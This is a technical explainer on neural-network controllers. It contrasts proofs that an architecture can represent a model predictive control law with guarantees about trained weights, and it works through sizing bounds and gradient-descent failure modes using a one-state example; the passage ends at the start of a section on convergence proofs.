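# Architectural guarantees and trained-network guarantees for neural controllers

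## Controllers, networks and three kinds of guarantee

A neural controller is a neural network that takes measurements of a physical system, such as the angle of a pendulum or the speed of a cart, and returns the force, voltage or valve setting to apply next. Engineers often train one to imitate an existing controller that works but needs too much computation. Running the network takes only simple arithmetic, so it fits on a small embedded chip. The drawback is that its behaviour depends on weights, possibly thousands of them, that a training algorithm chooses by fitting data. Nobody designs that behaviour piece by piece, so someone has to show afterwards that it is safe.

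Before training, one can prove that a network of a certain size and layout is large enough, meaning that some choice of weights would make it behave correctly. After training, one can prove something about the weights that training produced. Researchers call a layout with the first kind of proof an "assured architecture". Training may still fail to find suitable weights, so the term does not mean that the finished controller is guaranteed to behave correctly. A safe controller may not need the first kind of proof at all.

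### The closed loop

Control theory describes a system by its state, a list of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines what the system does next. A linear system in discrete time follows x⁺ = Ax + Bu, where x is the current state, u is the input and x⁺ is the state one step later. A state-feedback controller is a function κ that maps the current state to an input. Substituting u = κ(x) gives the closed loop x⁺ = Ax + Bκ(x), in which the system and controller affect each other. Actuators have limits, so u must stay within bounds. The state is usually bounded too, as when a cart must stay on a track of fixed length.

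A system with one state and one input is enough to show most of what matters:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with x in [−4, 4] and u in [−1, 1].

With no input, the state grows by a fifth at every step, and this growth is dangerous because the input is limited. At x = 5, the strongest possible correction gives 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5, and beyond 5 no permitted input stops the growth. The range [−4, 4] leaves only a little room before that point.

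The target controller, the known control law that a network must reproduce, is u = −2x clipped to [−1, 1]. When x is between −0.5 and 0.5, the clipping has no effect and the closed loop is x⁺ = 1.2x − 2x = −0.8x, so the state flips sign and shrinks by a fifth each step. Above 0.5, the input is −1 and the next state is 1.2x − 1, which rises from −0.4 at x = 0.5 to 3.8 at x = 4. The negative side is symmetric, so one step of the exact closed loop takes every state in [−4, 4] to a state in [−3.8, 3.8].

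That makes [−4, 4] an invariant set, meaning that once the state is inside, it never leaves. The closed loop is also stable, which here means that the state settles at the origin and that a small push away from the origin causes only a small deviation. Starting from 4, the state moves to 3.8, 3.56 and about 3.27, and by the ninth step it is inside the middle region, where it decays.

Invariance and stability are both examples of a specification, a statement of what the closed loop must do. Ferlez and Shoukry (2021), in *Assured Neural Network Architectures for Control and Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, point out that such specifications are usually binary, since a controller either makes the system safe or does not. Training, by contrast, reduces a cost function without requiring it to reach any particular value.

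### Model predictive control and its flat pieces

In much of this literature the target is a model predictive controller. At every time step, model predictive control (MPC) finds the sequence of inputs over the next N steps that minimises a quadratic cost while keeping the predicted states and inputs within their limits. The cost penalises large inputs and states far from the origin. The controller applies the first input, measures the new state and solves the problem again. Designers usually choose the cost and constraint at the end of the horizon so that the closed loop is stable and the optimisation problem remains feasible, as Karg and Lucia (2018) explain in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*. Having to solve the problem at every sampling instant historically confined MPC to slow systems such as chemical plants.

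Bemporad, Morari and colleagues (2002), in *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems*, showed that for a linear system with a quadratic cost and linear constraints one can do the optimisation in advance. The resulting control law is a continuous piecewise-affine function: finitely many regions with flat sides cover the permitted states, and on region i the input is Kᵢx + gᵢ, a matrix times the state plus a constant. (Many papers write "piecewise linear" for the same thing.)

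The one-state system shows why. With a horizon of one step, the controller minimises (1.2x + u)² + 0.2u² over inputs in [−1, 1]. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −x, which is within the limits when x is between −1 and 1. When x is above 1, the lower input limit binds and the best input is −1. When x is below −1, the upper limit binds and the best input is 1. The formula changes exactly where the set of binding limits changes, and there are three such sets (neither limit, the lower or the upper), so the law has three pieces.

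The general argument has the same shape. After substituting the model into the cost and shifting the variables, the MPC problem becomes

minimise ½ zᵀHz subject to Gz ≤ W + Sx,

where z stands for the (shifted) sequence of inputs and the current state x appears only on the right-hand side of the constraints. Suppose one knew which constraints hold with equality at the optimum, the "active" ones, and wrote Gₐ, Wₐ and Sₐ for their rows. The conditions for an optimum would then include two sets of linear equations, Hz + Gₐᵀλ = 0 and Gₐz = Wₐ + Sₐx, with λ a vector of multipliers, one per active constraint. The first gives z = −H⁻¹Gₐᵀλ. Substituting that into the second makes λ an affine function of x (if the active rows are independent; degenerate cases need separate treatment), and so z and the input are affine in x as well. The guess about the active constraints stays right as long as λ has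 no negative entries and the remaining constraints still hold. Those are linear inequalities in x, so they mark out a region with flat sides. There are only finitely many sets of constraints to guess, hence finitely many pieces.

The explicit law behaves exactly as the original controller does and inherits all the stability and performance properties of MPC (Bemporad, 2000, *Explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming*). It needs less computing time but more memory. For a pendulum on a cart, with four states and one input, Karg and Lucia count 91 regions at a horizon of three steps, 323 at five and 1,638 at ten. A compact network is an attractive replacement because it avoids storing such a table and searching it for the current region at every step.

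*Constrained Optimal Control of Linear and Hybrid Systems* (Borrelli, 2003) shows that the optimal law is continuous for constrained linear systems, but for hybrid systems, which switch between modes, its pieces can be defined on non-convex and disconnected sets. Such a law may jump at a boundary between pieces, and the networks described next cannot reproduce a jump exactly.

The target u = −2x with clipping has the same three-piece form as the one-step MPC law, but it is not an MPC law of this kind because no cost of the form above produces a gain larger than 1.2 on this system. The target uses a gain of 2, which over-corrects, to keep the arithmetic short.

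### Architecture and weights

A ReLU network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a vector z and returns max(Wz + b, 0), entry by entry, where W is a matrix and b a vector; the last layer usually omits the maximum. The entries of all the W's and b's are the weights. Ferlez and Shoukry (2019), in *AReN*, write Θ for the list of matrices and Arch(Θ) for the list of their dimensions. Arch(Θ) is the architecture, which specifies the number of layers, their sizes and how they connect, but not the weights. An architecture therefore defines a family of functions, and choosing the weights selects one of them. Every function in the family is continuous and piecewise affine, because affine maps and max(·, 0) are and composition preserves the property, which is why control engineers pair these networks with MPC.

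For the one-state target, two hidden neurons are enough:

u = 1 − ReLU(2x + 1) + ReLU(2x − 1).

Below −0.5 both ReLU terms are zero and the output is 1. Between −0.5 and 0.5 only the first is active, and the output is 1 − (2x + 1) = −2x. Above 0.5 both are active, and the output is 1 − (2x + 1) + (2x − 1) = −1. The network therefore matches the target exactly at every state, using seven numbers. Doubling the numbers inside one ReLU and halving the coefficient in front of it leaves the function unchanged, so infinitely many choices of weights are correct. A single hidden neuron could not represent the target, because its output bends at one point and the target bends at two. Finding a sufficient network size is harder when the controller has thousands of pieces that nobody has written down.

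In practice, people train neural controllers, usually by imitation, instead of writing the weights by hand as above. Karg and Lucia ran the exact MPC controller from many random initial states and recorded each state along with the input it computed there. That gave them 25,952 pairs for a system of two masses on springs and 88,341 for the pendulum on a cart. They then used Adam, a variant of stochastic gradient descent, to look for weights that minimise the mean squared difference between the network's output and the recorded input.

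This procedure reduces an average error, which is the difference averaged over a distribution of states. The uniform error is the largest difference over all states of interest, including those far from every sample.

### Three guarantees and which implies which

For a fixed architecture, N(Θ) is the controller that the weights Θ produce. P is a property of controllers, such as "equals the target everywhere on [−4, 4]" or "keeps [−4, 4] invariant".

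- An existence guarantee is a proof that there is some Θ for which N(Θ) has P.
- An all-weights guarantee is a proof that N(Θ) has P for every Θ.
- A trained-network guarantee is a proof that N(Θ*) has P, where Θ* is the particular list of weights that training produced.

An all-weights guarantee implies a trained-network guarantee because it covers the trained weights Θ*. A trained-network guarantee implies an existence guarantee for the same property and architecture because Θ* is an example of weights with that property. The converse implications do not hold.

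The two-neuron architecture can reproduce the target exactly with some choice of weights, so it has an existence guarantee for the strongest property one could ask for. But if all seven parameters are zero, the controller always outputs zero, and the closed loop takes x = 4 to 4.8 in one step. Because both controllers belong to the same architecture, one cannot tell from the architecture alone whether training will produce the first, the second or something in between.

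Some properties, typically modest ones, can be guaranteed for all weights. If the designer clips the network's output to [−1, 1], the controller respects its input limits whatever the weights are. Karg and Lucia used such saturation in both of their case studies. Clipping does not guarantee invariance here, because it leaves the all-zero network's output unchanged and the state still escapes.

The words "for the same property" matter because an architecture can have an existence guarantee for one property but not another. For example, the network u = 1 − ReLU(0.25x + 1) has one hidden neuron. On [−4, 4] the expression inside the ReLU is never negative, so u = −0.25x, which stays within the input limits, and the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.95x. This keeps [−4, 4] invariant, and the state converges slowly to the origin. However, no network with one hidden neuron can equal the target. This smaller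 architecture therefore has an existence guarantee for "keeps the state in range" but not for "equals the target". An engineer who trained such a network, checked the resulting weights and found them safe could justifiably use it without first proving anything about architectures.

A large enough network is necessary in one sense, which follows from the contrapositive of the second implication. If no choice of weights in an architecture has P, training that architecture cannot produce a network with P. The architecture must therefore have the capacity for P, but it does not follow that someone must prove this before training starts.

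Karg and Lucia consider both the architecture and the trained network in one paper. They prove that there "always exist parameters" with which networks of a stated size represent a given MPC law exactly. They don't claim this exactness for networks trained on data, and note that the output of such networks may violate the constraints of the MPC problem. To address these violations, they propose a correction step and statistical checks.

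### How close is close enough

A trained network will almost never match its target exactly, so a useful argument has to tolerate some error. For the one-state system, suppose the network's output differs from the target's by at most ε at every state in [−4, 4]. The input enters the system with coefficient 1, so the next state differs by at most ε from the one the target would produce, which lies in [−3.8, 3.8]. If ε is at most 0.2, the actual next state therefore lies in [−4, 4]. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the network keeps [−4, 4] invariant. Its raw output could slightly exceed the input limits, but clipping fixes that without increasing the error, because the target is already within the limits.

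This reduces a question about behaviour over unlimited time to a question about one number, the uniform error. The error must be measured uniformly because at x = 4 an error slightly above 0.2 in the wrong direction carries the state out of range, however accurate the network is elsewhere.

The tolerance is sufficient for invariance but not necessary. The one-neuron controller above misses the target by 0.875 at x = 0.5 and is still safe. An error of 0.2 preserves invariance but can prevent the state from settling at the origin. If the network outputs −0.8 at x = 4, where the target outputs −1, the next state is 4.8 − 0.8 = 4, so the system stays at the edge of its range.

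### Where "assured architecture" comes from

The phrase goes back to Ferlez and Shoukry's 2019 paper. Their algorithm, AReN, generates what they call Assured ReLU Architectures. It takes a description of an MPC problem (the matrices of the linear system, the cost function, the horizon and the limits) and returns a list of layer sizes. They were reacting to the usual practice of picking an architecture by rule of thumb, or training many and keeping the best, neither of which shows whether the architecture was adequate.

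The AReN paper formally poses an existence problem, which is to choose an architecture for which some assignment of real-valued weights makes the network equal to the MPC law at every state in a bounded region. Given such an architecture, the paper says, "the training algorithm can choose the optimal MPC controller" from among the weights available to it. The paper does not show that training will do so, and it describes AReN as a partial answer to the lack of assurances about performance and stability.

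Elsewhere in the same paper, Ferlez and Shoukry compare AReN with automated searches over network designs and describe its output more loosely, as an architecture "guaranteed to control the underlying physical system adequately". This cannot be literally true, because an architecture controls nothing until it has weights, and some of the available weights will be bad. The formal problem is the more reliable version of the claim. The experiments are consistent with that narrower version, since they involve no trained controller. They time the step that bounds the number of pieces in the MPC law, on problems with different numbers of states and different horizons.

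Later work extended the same form of guarantee to a wider class of problems. Ferlez, Sun and Shoukry (2020), in *Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Architectures for Control of Nonlinear Systems*, moved from linear to nonlinear systems and designed an architecture for an inverted pendulum. In the 2021 paper, Ferlez and Shoukry no longer need a known target. They assume that some controller meets the specification with a margin, keeps a bounded set of states invariant, and has a known limit on how sharply its output can change between nearby states. They also need similar limits for the system itself. From these assumptions they derive an architecture in which some choice of weights meets the same specification, though without the margin.

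They ask the existence question because a controller either meets a safety specification or fails it. When the aim is a low average error, an architecture that is too small only gives a somewhat worse score, which the engineer may decide to accept. But an architecture may have no weights that meet a safety specification, and then more data and longer training cannot help.

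## Proving that a network is large enough to implement a controller

A proof that suitable weights exist usually shows how to choose them. Ferlez and Shoukry do this in the AReN paper for an MPC law, without computing the law itself. They rewrite the law in a form that a ReLU network can implement term by term. The size of that form depends on N, the number of distinct affine pieces in the law, and M, the number of ways those pieces can be ordered from largest to smallest as the state varies. AReN bounds N from the matrices of the MPC problem, bounds M from N, and computes layer sizes from the two bounds.

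### A maximum of minimums

A ReLU network has no separate place to store the regions of a piecewise-affine law, so AReN uses a description that does without them, the two-level lattice form:

f(x) = maxᵢ minⱼ∈ₛᵢ ℓⱼ(x), with i running from 1 to M.

Here ℓ₁, …, ℓ_N are the affine pieces, each extended to all states, and s₁, …, s_M are subsets of them. The one-state target has the pieces 1, −2x and −1, and its lattice form is

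u = max{min(1, −2x), −1}.

At x = 4, the inner minimum is −8, and the outer maximum raises it to −1. At x = −4, the inner minimum is 1, and the outer maximum does not change it. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, the result is −2x.

In general, the subsets depend on the ranking of the pieces by value, which can change only where two pieces are equal. In the example, 1 and −2x are equal at x = −0.5, −2x and −1 are equal at x = 0.5, and 1 and −1 are never equal. These two points divide the line into three "unique-order regions", within which the ranking stays the same. Because f is continuous, it can switch between two pieces only where they are equal, so it follows a single piece throughout each region. The subset for a region contains that piece and every piece that is larger there, so its minimum equals f in the region. The subset is {1, −2x} both below −0.5 and in the middle region. Above 0.5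 it is {1, −1}, whose minimum is always −1. The maximum of the three minimums is the formula above.

This works only if the minimum of a subset chosen for one region never exceeds f in another, which continuity ensures. Consider the graph of f along the straight line from a state y in the subset's region to any other state x, and the chord joining the graph's two ends. Because the graph has no breaks, at least one of its pieces, extended along the whole line, lies on or above the chord at y and on or below it at x. That piece belongs to the subset, so the subset's minimum at x is at most f(x). If the graph had a jump, there might be no such piece, so the method excludes hybrid MPC laws that jump. AReN takes the general theorem from Tarela and Martínez (1999).

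### Building max and min from ReLUs

Two identities turn the lattice form into a network:

max{a, b} = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2 and |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

Since z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), four neurons can compute the maximum of two numbers. Their inputs are a + b, −a − b, a − b and b − a, and their output weights are ½, −½, ½ and ½. Changing the sign of the last two weights gives the minimum. For a longer list, the network compares the numbers in pairs, then compares the results in pairs, and so on until one number is left. If a round has an odd number of entries, the network duplicates one of them.

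A tournament of 129 numbers takes eight rounds, and therefore eight hidden layers. Researchers have not settled how far this depth can be reduced. *Depth-Bounds for Neural Networks via the Braid Arrangement* (2025) proves that three hidden layers cannot compute the maximum of 128 inputs and zero, but the proof assumes that neurons bend only where two inputs are equal or an input is zero.

The complete AReN architecture has a linear layer, then M minimum networks in parallel, then one maximum network with M inputs. The linear layer computes the affine pieces and sends copies of them to the minimum networks. Since nobody knows the subsets in advance, each minimum network has enough inputs for all N pieces, and the weights fill any unused inputs with repeated pieces. Repeats don't change the minimum because min(a, a) = a. A controller with several outputs needs one copy of this structure per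 output.

The same trick lets AReN use upper bounds on N and M instead of exact values. Extra neurons can duplicate an existing piece, and an extra minimum network can duplicate an existing subset, so the output stays the same. Setting the extra weights to zero would not be safe. If a spare minimum network in the one-state example outputs 0, the controller becomes max{min(1, −2x), −1, 0}. At x = 4 its output is 0 instead of −1, and the state moves to 4.8, outside the permitted range. Overestimating N or M therefore adds neurons but never invalidates the existence guarantee, whereas underestimating them can invalidate it.

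### Counting pieces without solving for them

Each piece of an MPC law comes from a set of active constraints. With ρ inequality constraints there are 2^ρ such sets, which gives a crude upper bound on the number of pieces. AReN lowers this bound by discarding sets that could never determine the input.

The test uses the matrix GH⁻¹Gᵀ, which is built from the cost matrix H and the constraint matrix G of the MPC problem and has one row per constraint. A set of constraints passes if some vector has a negative product with every row in the set. For the one-step controller of the previous section, the constraints are u ≤ 1 and −u ≤ 1, and the two rows are proportional to (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A vector can make either product negative, but not both, because the two products add up to zero. Three sets therefore pass (the empty set, the upper limit alone and the lower limit alone), which matches the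 number of pieces in the control law.

For every piece of the controller, at least one set of constraints passes the test. A set fails only when some non-negative combination of its rows in G cancels to zero, as the rows for opposite limits on the same input do. For any state, some set of active constraints with linearly independent rows accounts for the optimal input, and independent rows cannot cancel, so that set passes. Because the test does not depend on the current state, AReN can avoid solving the MPC problem, but it also counts sets that no state ever activates.

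AReN alternates between two standard solvers because checking all 2^ρ sets one by one would take too long. A satisfiability solver, a program that searches for true-or-false assignments obeying logical rules, proposes the largest set not yet excluded. A linear program then checks whether the required vector exists. If the vector exists, the algorithm records the set and excludes its subsets, which also pass. Otherwise, it finds a small group of conflicting constraints and forbids that combination from then on. When no sets remain to propose, the algorithm counts the distinct subsets of the recorded sets.

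### Counting orderings

Two affine pieces are equal along a hyperplane, which is a point when there is one state, a line when there are two and a plane when there are three. To bound the number of orderings, AReN uses a general fact: H hyperplanes divide an n-dimensional space into at most

C(H, 0) + C(H, 1) + … + C(H, n)

regions, where C(H, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. For fixed n the sum grows like Hⁿ/n!, as *Fast BATLLNN* (2021), a paper on faster verification of lattice networks, points out.

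The final theorem of the AReN preprint misapplies this formula by using N for H. H can be as large as N(N−1)/2, because each pair of the N pieces can have its own hyperplane. For example, four lines with different slopes can cross at six points, which gives seven orderings, but the formula with H = 4 allows for only five. Chen, Garudadri and Rao (2022), in *Improved Bounds on Neural Complexity for Representing Piecewise Linear Functions*, count all the pairs and cap the result at the number of permutations of the pieces.

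If M is too small, the proof no longer shows that the network is large enough. The network might still be adequate, because different orderings can require the same subset, as two of the three did in the one-state example, but that would need its own proof. The simple repair is to set M to N(N−1)/2, but this greatly increases the number of minimum networks. For Karg and Lucia's four-state pendulum on a cart, with its 1,638 regions taken as N, the number rises from about 3 × 10¹¹ under the preprint's formula to about 1.3 × 10²³ under the corrected one.

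Even small cases produce large architectures. The one-state target has three pieces, which also form three pairs, so both versions give M = 4. The resulting architecture has 60 neurons in four hidden layers, although the controller needs only two neurons.

### What the AReN experiments measured

Ferlez and Shoukry timed the counting of pieces because it is the slowest step of AReN. Their test problems had one input and one output. When they increased the number of states and kept the constraints fixed, each run took less than a minute and a half. The number of states doesn't affect the count, since ρ depends only on the horizon and the numbers of inputs and outputs. They then fixed the number of states at 100 and added constraints. The algorithm took less than an hour and a half on a system for which it counted more than 300,000 regions. In both experiments the bound was about a tenth of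 2^ρ.

These timings show that one can bound N quickly, but not that the resulting architecture is usable. Ferlez and Shoukry report no layer sizes for these problems. With 100 states and N = 300,000, even the preprint's smaller formula for M gives roughly 10³⁹⁰ minimum networks. Nobody could build an architecture that large, so the existence guarantee, though true, has no practical use for this problem.

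### Other exact constructions

Karg and Lucia prove exact representation by another route. Any scalar piecewise-affine function is the difference of two convex ones, and a convex piecewise-affine function is simply the maximum of its pieces. The one-state target, for instance, is

u = max(1, 2x) − max(0, 2x + 1),

which is the two-neuron network of the previous section rearranged. No minimums appear, so there are no subsets to choose and no orderings to count.

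Karg and Lucia use narrow, deep networks. For a convex function with r pieces and n states, the network has depth r and n + 1 neurons in each hidden layer. It computes a running maximum of the pieces. If m is the largest of the pieces so far and f is the next piece, the new maximum is f + ReLU(m − f), which takes one neuron. The other n neurons pass the state along unchanged, which a ReLU can do because Karg and Lucia first rescale each state to lie between 0 and 1. A control law with one input needs two such networks, one for each convex part.

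Finding the two depths requires splitting the law into its convex parts, which requires the explicit law. AReN was designed to avoid this computation. Karg and Lucia illustrate their theorem with a two-state oscillator whose law has five regions and splits into two convex parts with three regions each. They took the architecture from the theorem but trained the weights instead of constructing them. They trained the two networks on 1,000 random points and stopped once the largest error was below 0.001, which they "consider to be an exact representation". The trained weights therefore differ slightly from the weights whose existence the theorem proves.

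They also motivate deep networks by the number of regions such networks can have. By the bound they cite, a network with two inputs, one output and six hidden layers of ten neurons can have more than nine million regions with only 591 weights. But the network cannot represent every law with nine million regions, because the pieces of such a law could have millions of independent coefficients, and 591 weights are too few to set them all.

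Arora and colleagues (2018) used a third representation, in which the function is a sum of terms, each plus or minus a maximum of at most n + 1 affine functions. It needs only about log₂(n + 1) hidden layers, however many pieces the law has. Ferlez and Shoukry rejected it for AReN because the number of terms depends on the actual pieces, which they do not compute. The representation also isn't unique. They note that |x| equals both the single term max{x, −x} and max{−x, 3x + 4} − max{0, 4x + 4} + max{0, 2x}.

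Chen and colleagues later found much smaller networks by choosing the depth according to the number of pieces instead of the number of states. The first published bound on the number of neurons, by He and colleagues (2020), had grown exponentially with the product of the number of pieces and the number of distinct affine functions among them. Chen and colleagues prove that a continuous function with q convex pieces needs at most

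(3·2ᵏ + 2k − 3)q + 3·2ᵏ − 2k − 3

hidden neurons, where k is log₂ q rounded up. This is roughly quadratic in q and does not depend on the number of states at all. For the pendulum's 1,638 regions it comes to about ten million neurons. AReN's count of constraint sets is also a bound on q, because each set yields one convex region, so the two results fit together. For the timed problem with 300,000 regions and 100 states, the bound falls from 10³⁹⁰ minimum networks to about 470 billion neurons. (Both figures assume that the law extends to all states without new pieces, since the theorem is about functions on the whole space.) That is still far too large for an embedded chip.

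Chen and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that computes the weights from an explicit list of pieces. If an engineer already has that list, the algorithm is more useful than an existence guarantee because it removes the need to train. The existence guarantee is more useful when the list is too long to compute or no target law is available.

### When the target is unknown

For nonlinear systems, Ferlez and colleagues, and later Ferlez and Shoukry, replace the known target with the assumptions outlined in the previous section. The outputs of the unknown controller Ψ at any two states differ by at most K_cont times the distance between those states (a Lipschitz bound). K_x and K_u are the matching bounds for the system's response to the state and the input. Ψ must meet the specification even if a disturbance moves the state by up to the margin δ at the end of every sampling period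 τ. Ψ must also keep the permitted set X invariant and move any state within δ of the edge of X to at least δ from the edge within one sampling period.

Nobody knows which controller Ψ is, so the architecture has to contain a good enough substitute for every controller that fits this description. The proof has two steps.

In the first step they find how good a substitute must be. Suppose its output differs from Ψ's by at most μ at every state. After one sampling period, the two closed loops have drifted apart by at most

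K_u μ τ exp((K_x + K_u K)τ),

where K is the substitute's own Lipschitz bound. The factor K_u μ τ is the direct effect of applying slightly wrong inputs for τ seconds, and the exponential allows for the discrepancy feeding back through the dynamics. If the total is below δ, the margin absorbs it, and the substitute meets the specification with no margin left over. The guarantee applies to the states at the sampling instants. One constant in the 2021 paper needs care. The substitute can be three times as steep as Ψ, so K should be 3K_cont, but the main theorem has 2K_cont. Anyone computing a size should use 3.

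In the second step they show that one fixed number of pieces is enough for every possible Ψ. They lay a grid over X with cells of side η, at most μ/(3K_cont) in the 2021 version, and divide each cell into n! simplices (triangles when there are two states) by cutting it wherever two coordinates within the cell are equal. The substitute equals Ψ at the grid points and is linear on each simplex. At any state, it interpolates between values of Ψ at grid points within 2η of that state, so its error is at most 2η·K_cont, which is less than μ. The number of simplices does not depend on Ψ, and the lattice construction turns that number into an architecture.

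The one-state example shows how conservative this is. There, K_cont = 2 and the largest error shown to preserve invariance is μ = 0.2. These values give cells 1/30 wide, so 240 cells cover [−4, 4], and the 2021 formula below gives 242 pieces. An architecture of that size contains a safe substitute for every controller of slope at most 2 whose closed loop takes [−4, 4] into [−3.8, 3.8]. Those controllers include the three-piece target and u = −0.25x, which has one piece.

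Write ext(X) for the width of X along its widest coordinate and m for the number of control inputs. The 2020 paper requires

N ≥ m · n! · (Σₖ 2^(2k−1)/(n−k)!) · (ext(X)/η)ⁿ, with k running from 1 to n,

and the 2021 paper requires, for each control input,

N ≥ n! · ⌈ext(X)/η + 2⌉ⁿ.

The earlier construction kept the controller constant on a block inside each cell and interpolated across the gaps between blocks, which used many more pieces. With one control input and 100 cells per side, the formulas give:

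| States | Pieces, 2020 formula | Pieces, 2021 formula | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200,000 | 20,808 | about 10 times |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10⁸ | 6.4 × 10⁶ | about 39 times |
| 4 | 3.9 × 10¹¹ | 2.6 × 10⁹ | about 150 times |

The two papers derive η from different conditions, so the table compares their formulas at equal grid sizes, not two designs for the same system. The improvement is large, but the formula still raises the number of cells per side to the power n. In the 2021 version, each extra state multiplies the count by several hundred. Halving the margin δ, with τ fixed, halves the permitted η and multiplies the count by about 2ⁿ. If X has narrow corners, it can require an even finer grid, because the grid needs points in each of them. Ferlez and Shoukry acknowledge that the 2020 paper overlooked this requirement.

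Ferlez and colleagues report sizes for a pendulum that look far more manageable, but the theorem does not guarantee that these sizes are sufficient. With the angle and angular velocity each ranging over [−1, 1], they compute between 235 pieces (for δ = 0.87) and 2,880 (for δ = 0.0275). The theorem assumes a controller that keeps this square invariant, and none exists. The angle changes at a rate equal to the angular velocity, so a pendulum at angle 1 that is still moving outwards leaves the square whatever the torque.

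The same figures also imply a K_cont of at most 0.1. Near the upright position, this pendulum's angular acceleration is about 19.6 times the angle, minus 16 times the angular velocity, plus 4 times the torque. To hold it upright, the torque must therefore change by more than 4.9 per radian. Raising K_cont to 4.9 at the same μ multiplies every size by about 2,400, so 235 pieces become more than half a million. The table therefore illustrates how the formula behaves, but is not evidence that 235 pieces are enough to control a pendulum.

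Ferlez and Shoukry also apply the 2021 argument to networks that model the system itself. Some choice of weights for such an architecture matches the true dynamics to within a chosen uniform error. A robust controller designed on the model also works on the real system if training has reached that error.

All the sizes in the table count pieces, and the number of neurons is larger. For 20,808 pieces, the bound of Chen and colleagues gives about two billion neurons. But none of these theorems claims that its architecture is the smallest possible, and for a fixed grid much smaller ones exist. With two states, measure x₁ and x₂ from a grid point in units of the cell width. The function

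max(0, 1 − max(0, x₁, x₂) + min(0, x₁, x₂))

is a tent that equals 1 at that grid point, falls to 0 at every other one, and is affine on each triangle. Multiplying each tent by the value of Ψ at its grid point and adding the results gives the same interpolation as before. Each tent takes seven neurons, so the whole network needs about 74,000.

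## Why training can miss weights that exist

Even when suitable weights exist, training has to find them. Gradient descent starts from random weights, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss (the average error), and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. It can get stuck where no small change lowers the loss, even if much better weights exist elsewhere. More data doesn't necessarily solve this. To separate this problem from errors between samples, we assume for now that data are unlimited, so the loss averages over every state of interest.

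### Neurons that never switch on

The two-neuron architecture for the one-state target computes

u = c + a₁ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + a₂ReLU(w₂x + b₂),

and some choice of these seven numbers matches the target exactly. Suppose both neurons start with input weight 1 and bias −10. For x in [−4, 4], x − 10 lies between −14 and −6, so both neurons output 0 at every state. The gradient for each output weight is proportional to the neuron's output, which is 0. The gradients for the input weight and bias are proportional to the slope of the ReLU, which is also 0. Only the constant c can learn. Its best value is the average of the target, which is 0 by symmetry, so the trained controller is u = 0.

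From x = 1, the state then grows by a fifth at each step. It reaches 3.58 after seven steps and 4.30 after eight, which is outside the permitted range. Longer training would not help, because with the bias at −10, a neuron stays inactive until its input weight exceeds 2.5 in absolute value, and no gradient moves the weight in that direction.

This minimal example is not typical, because common initialisation schemes use small or zero biases, so most neurons start with their bend inside the range of the data. Training can still push the bend out of that range. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) trained "student" networks to copy the outputs of a "teacher" network. Some student neurons ended up "dead" (inactive at every data point) and others "linear" (active at every data point). In experiments with one neuron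 in each network, no student that began with the wrong sign on its output weight matched the teacher. They show that, for a single neuron, unlimited Gaussian data would remove this trap because such data are unbounded. The states of a controlled system are usually bounded, so the trap remains however much data the engineer collects.

A trapped network can still be safe. Suppose one neuron in the example is active at every state and the other is inactive at every state. The controller is then a straight line, and small changes to the weights only produce other straight lines. Training converges to the best of these lines, about u = −0.373x. Its mean squared error is 0.17, compared with 0.92 for the all-zero controller and 0 for the target. With its output clipped to [−1, 1], this controller keeps [−4, 4] invariant and brings the state to the origin.

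### How often gradient descent gets trapped

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, measured how often training misses correct weights in a setting where they exist by construction. The target is a sum of k ReLU neurons with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1. The student is a sum of n ReLU neurons, with n at least k, so copying the target's weights and setting any spare neurons to zero gives zero loss. The inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution. They used a formula for the loss over the whole distribution, so a shortage of data cannot explain the failures.

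For each pair of sizes up to 20, they ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points. When a run stopped at a loss above zero, they used exact arithmetic to prove that a true local minimum lay within about two millionths of the final weights. This rules out slow training as the explanation. The table gives the share of runs that ended at such a minimum.

| Neurons in the target | Student of equal size | Student with one extra neuron |
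|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

With 20 neurons in both networks, 94% of runs failed. With two or more extra neurons, Safran and Shamir found no bad minima at any size they tried, though they did not prove that none exist.

These percentages do not carry over directly to controllers, because the networks had no biases and all output weights were fixed at 1. The trapped networks were also fairly accurate on average, with a mean squared error at 20 neurons of about 0.066, around 1% of the variance of the target's output. Whether such an error is acceptable in a controller depends on the largest error in the permitted range. Restarting training also helps. With a failure rate of 94%, about one run in seventeen succeeds, and an engineer who can compute the target can recognise the successful run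 by its loss.

*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) describes local minima in which some student neurons point away from the target neurons they should match. The other neurons shift slightly to compensate, and the combined gradient becomes zero. Turning a misaligned neuron around would first increase the loss, so gradient descent leaves it where it is. In simulations with 17 neurons and 10,000 starting points, the final losses clustered at a few levels, which correspond to different numbers of misaligned neurons.

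Adding neurons can help training escape spurious minima. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that one or two extra neurons turn several families of these minima into saddle points, where the loss decreases in some direction. Huang and colleagues find that two extra neurons remove most failures at size 17, but that minima with more misaligned neurons can persist.

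Whether training succeeds also depends on the target. Sandbrink and colleagues found very different success rates among teachers of the same size, with the lowest when the teacher's neurons were most alike. Success became rarer as they added teacher neurons and more common as they added inputs. An MPC law with few states and many pieces has the features that made training harder in these experiments, although none of the teachers was a controller.

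### What the convergence proofs cover

The usual reply is that large networks train well in practice. Even the small networks that Karg and Lucia trained for their oscillator came close to the target. Mathematicians have also proved that gradient descent succeeds in some cases, but these proofs rely on different assumptions.

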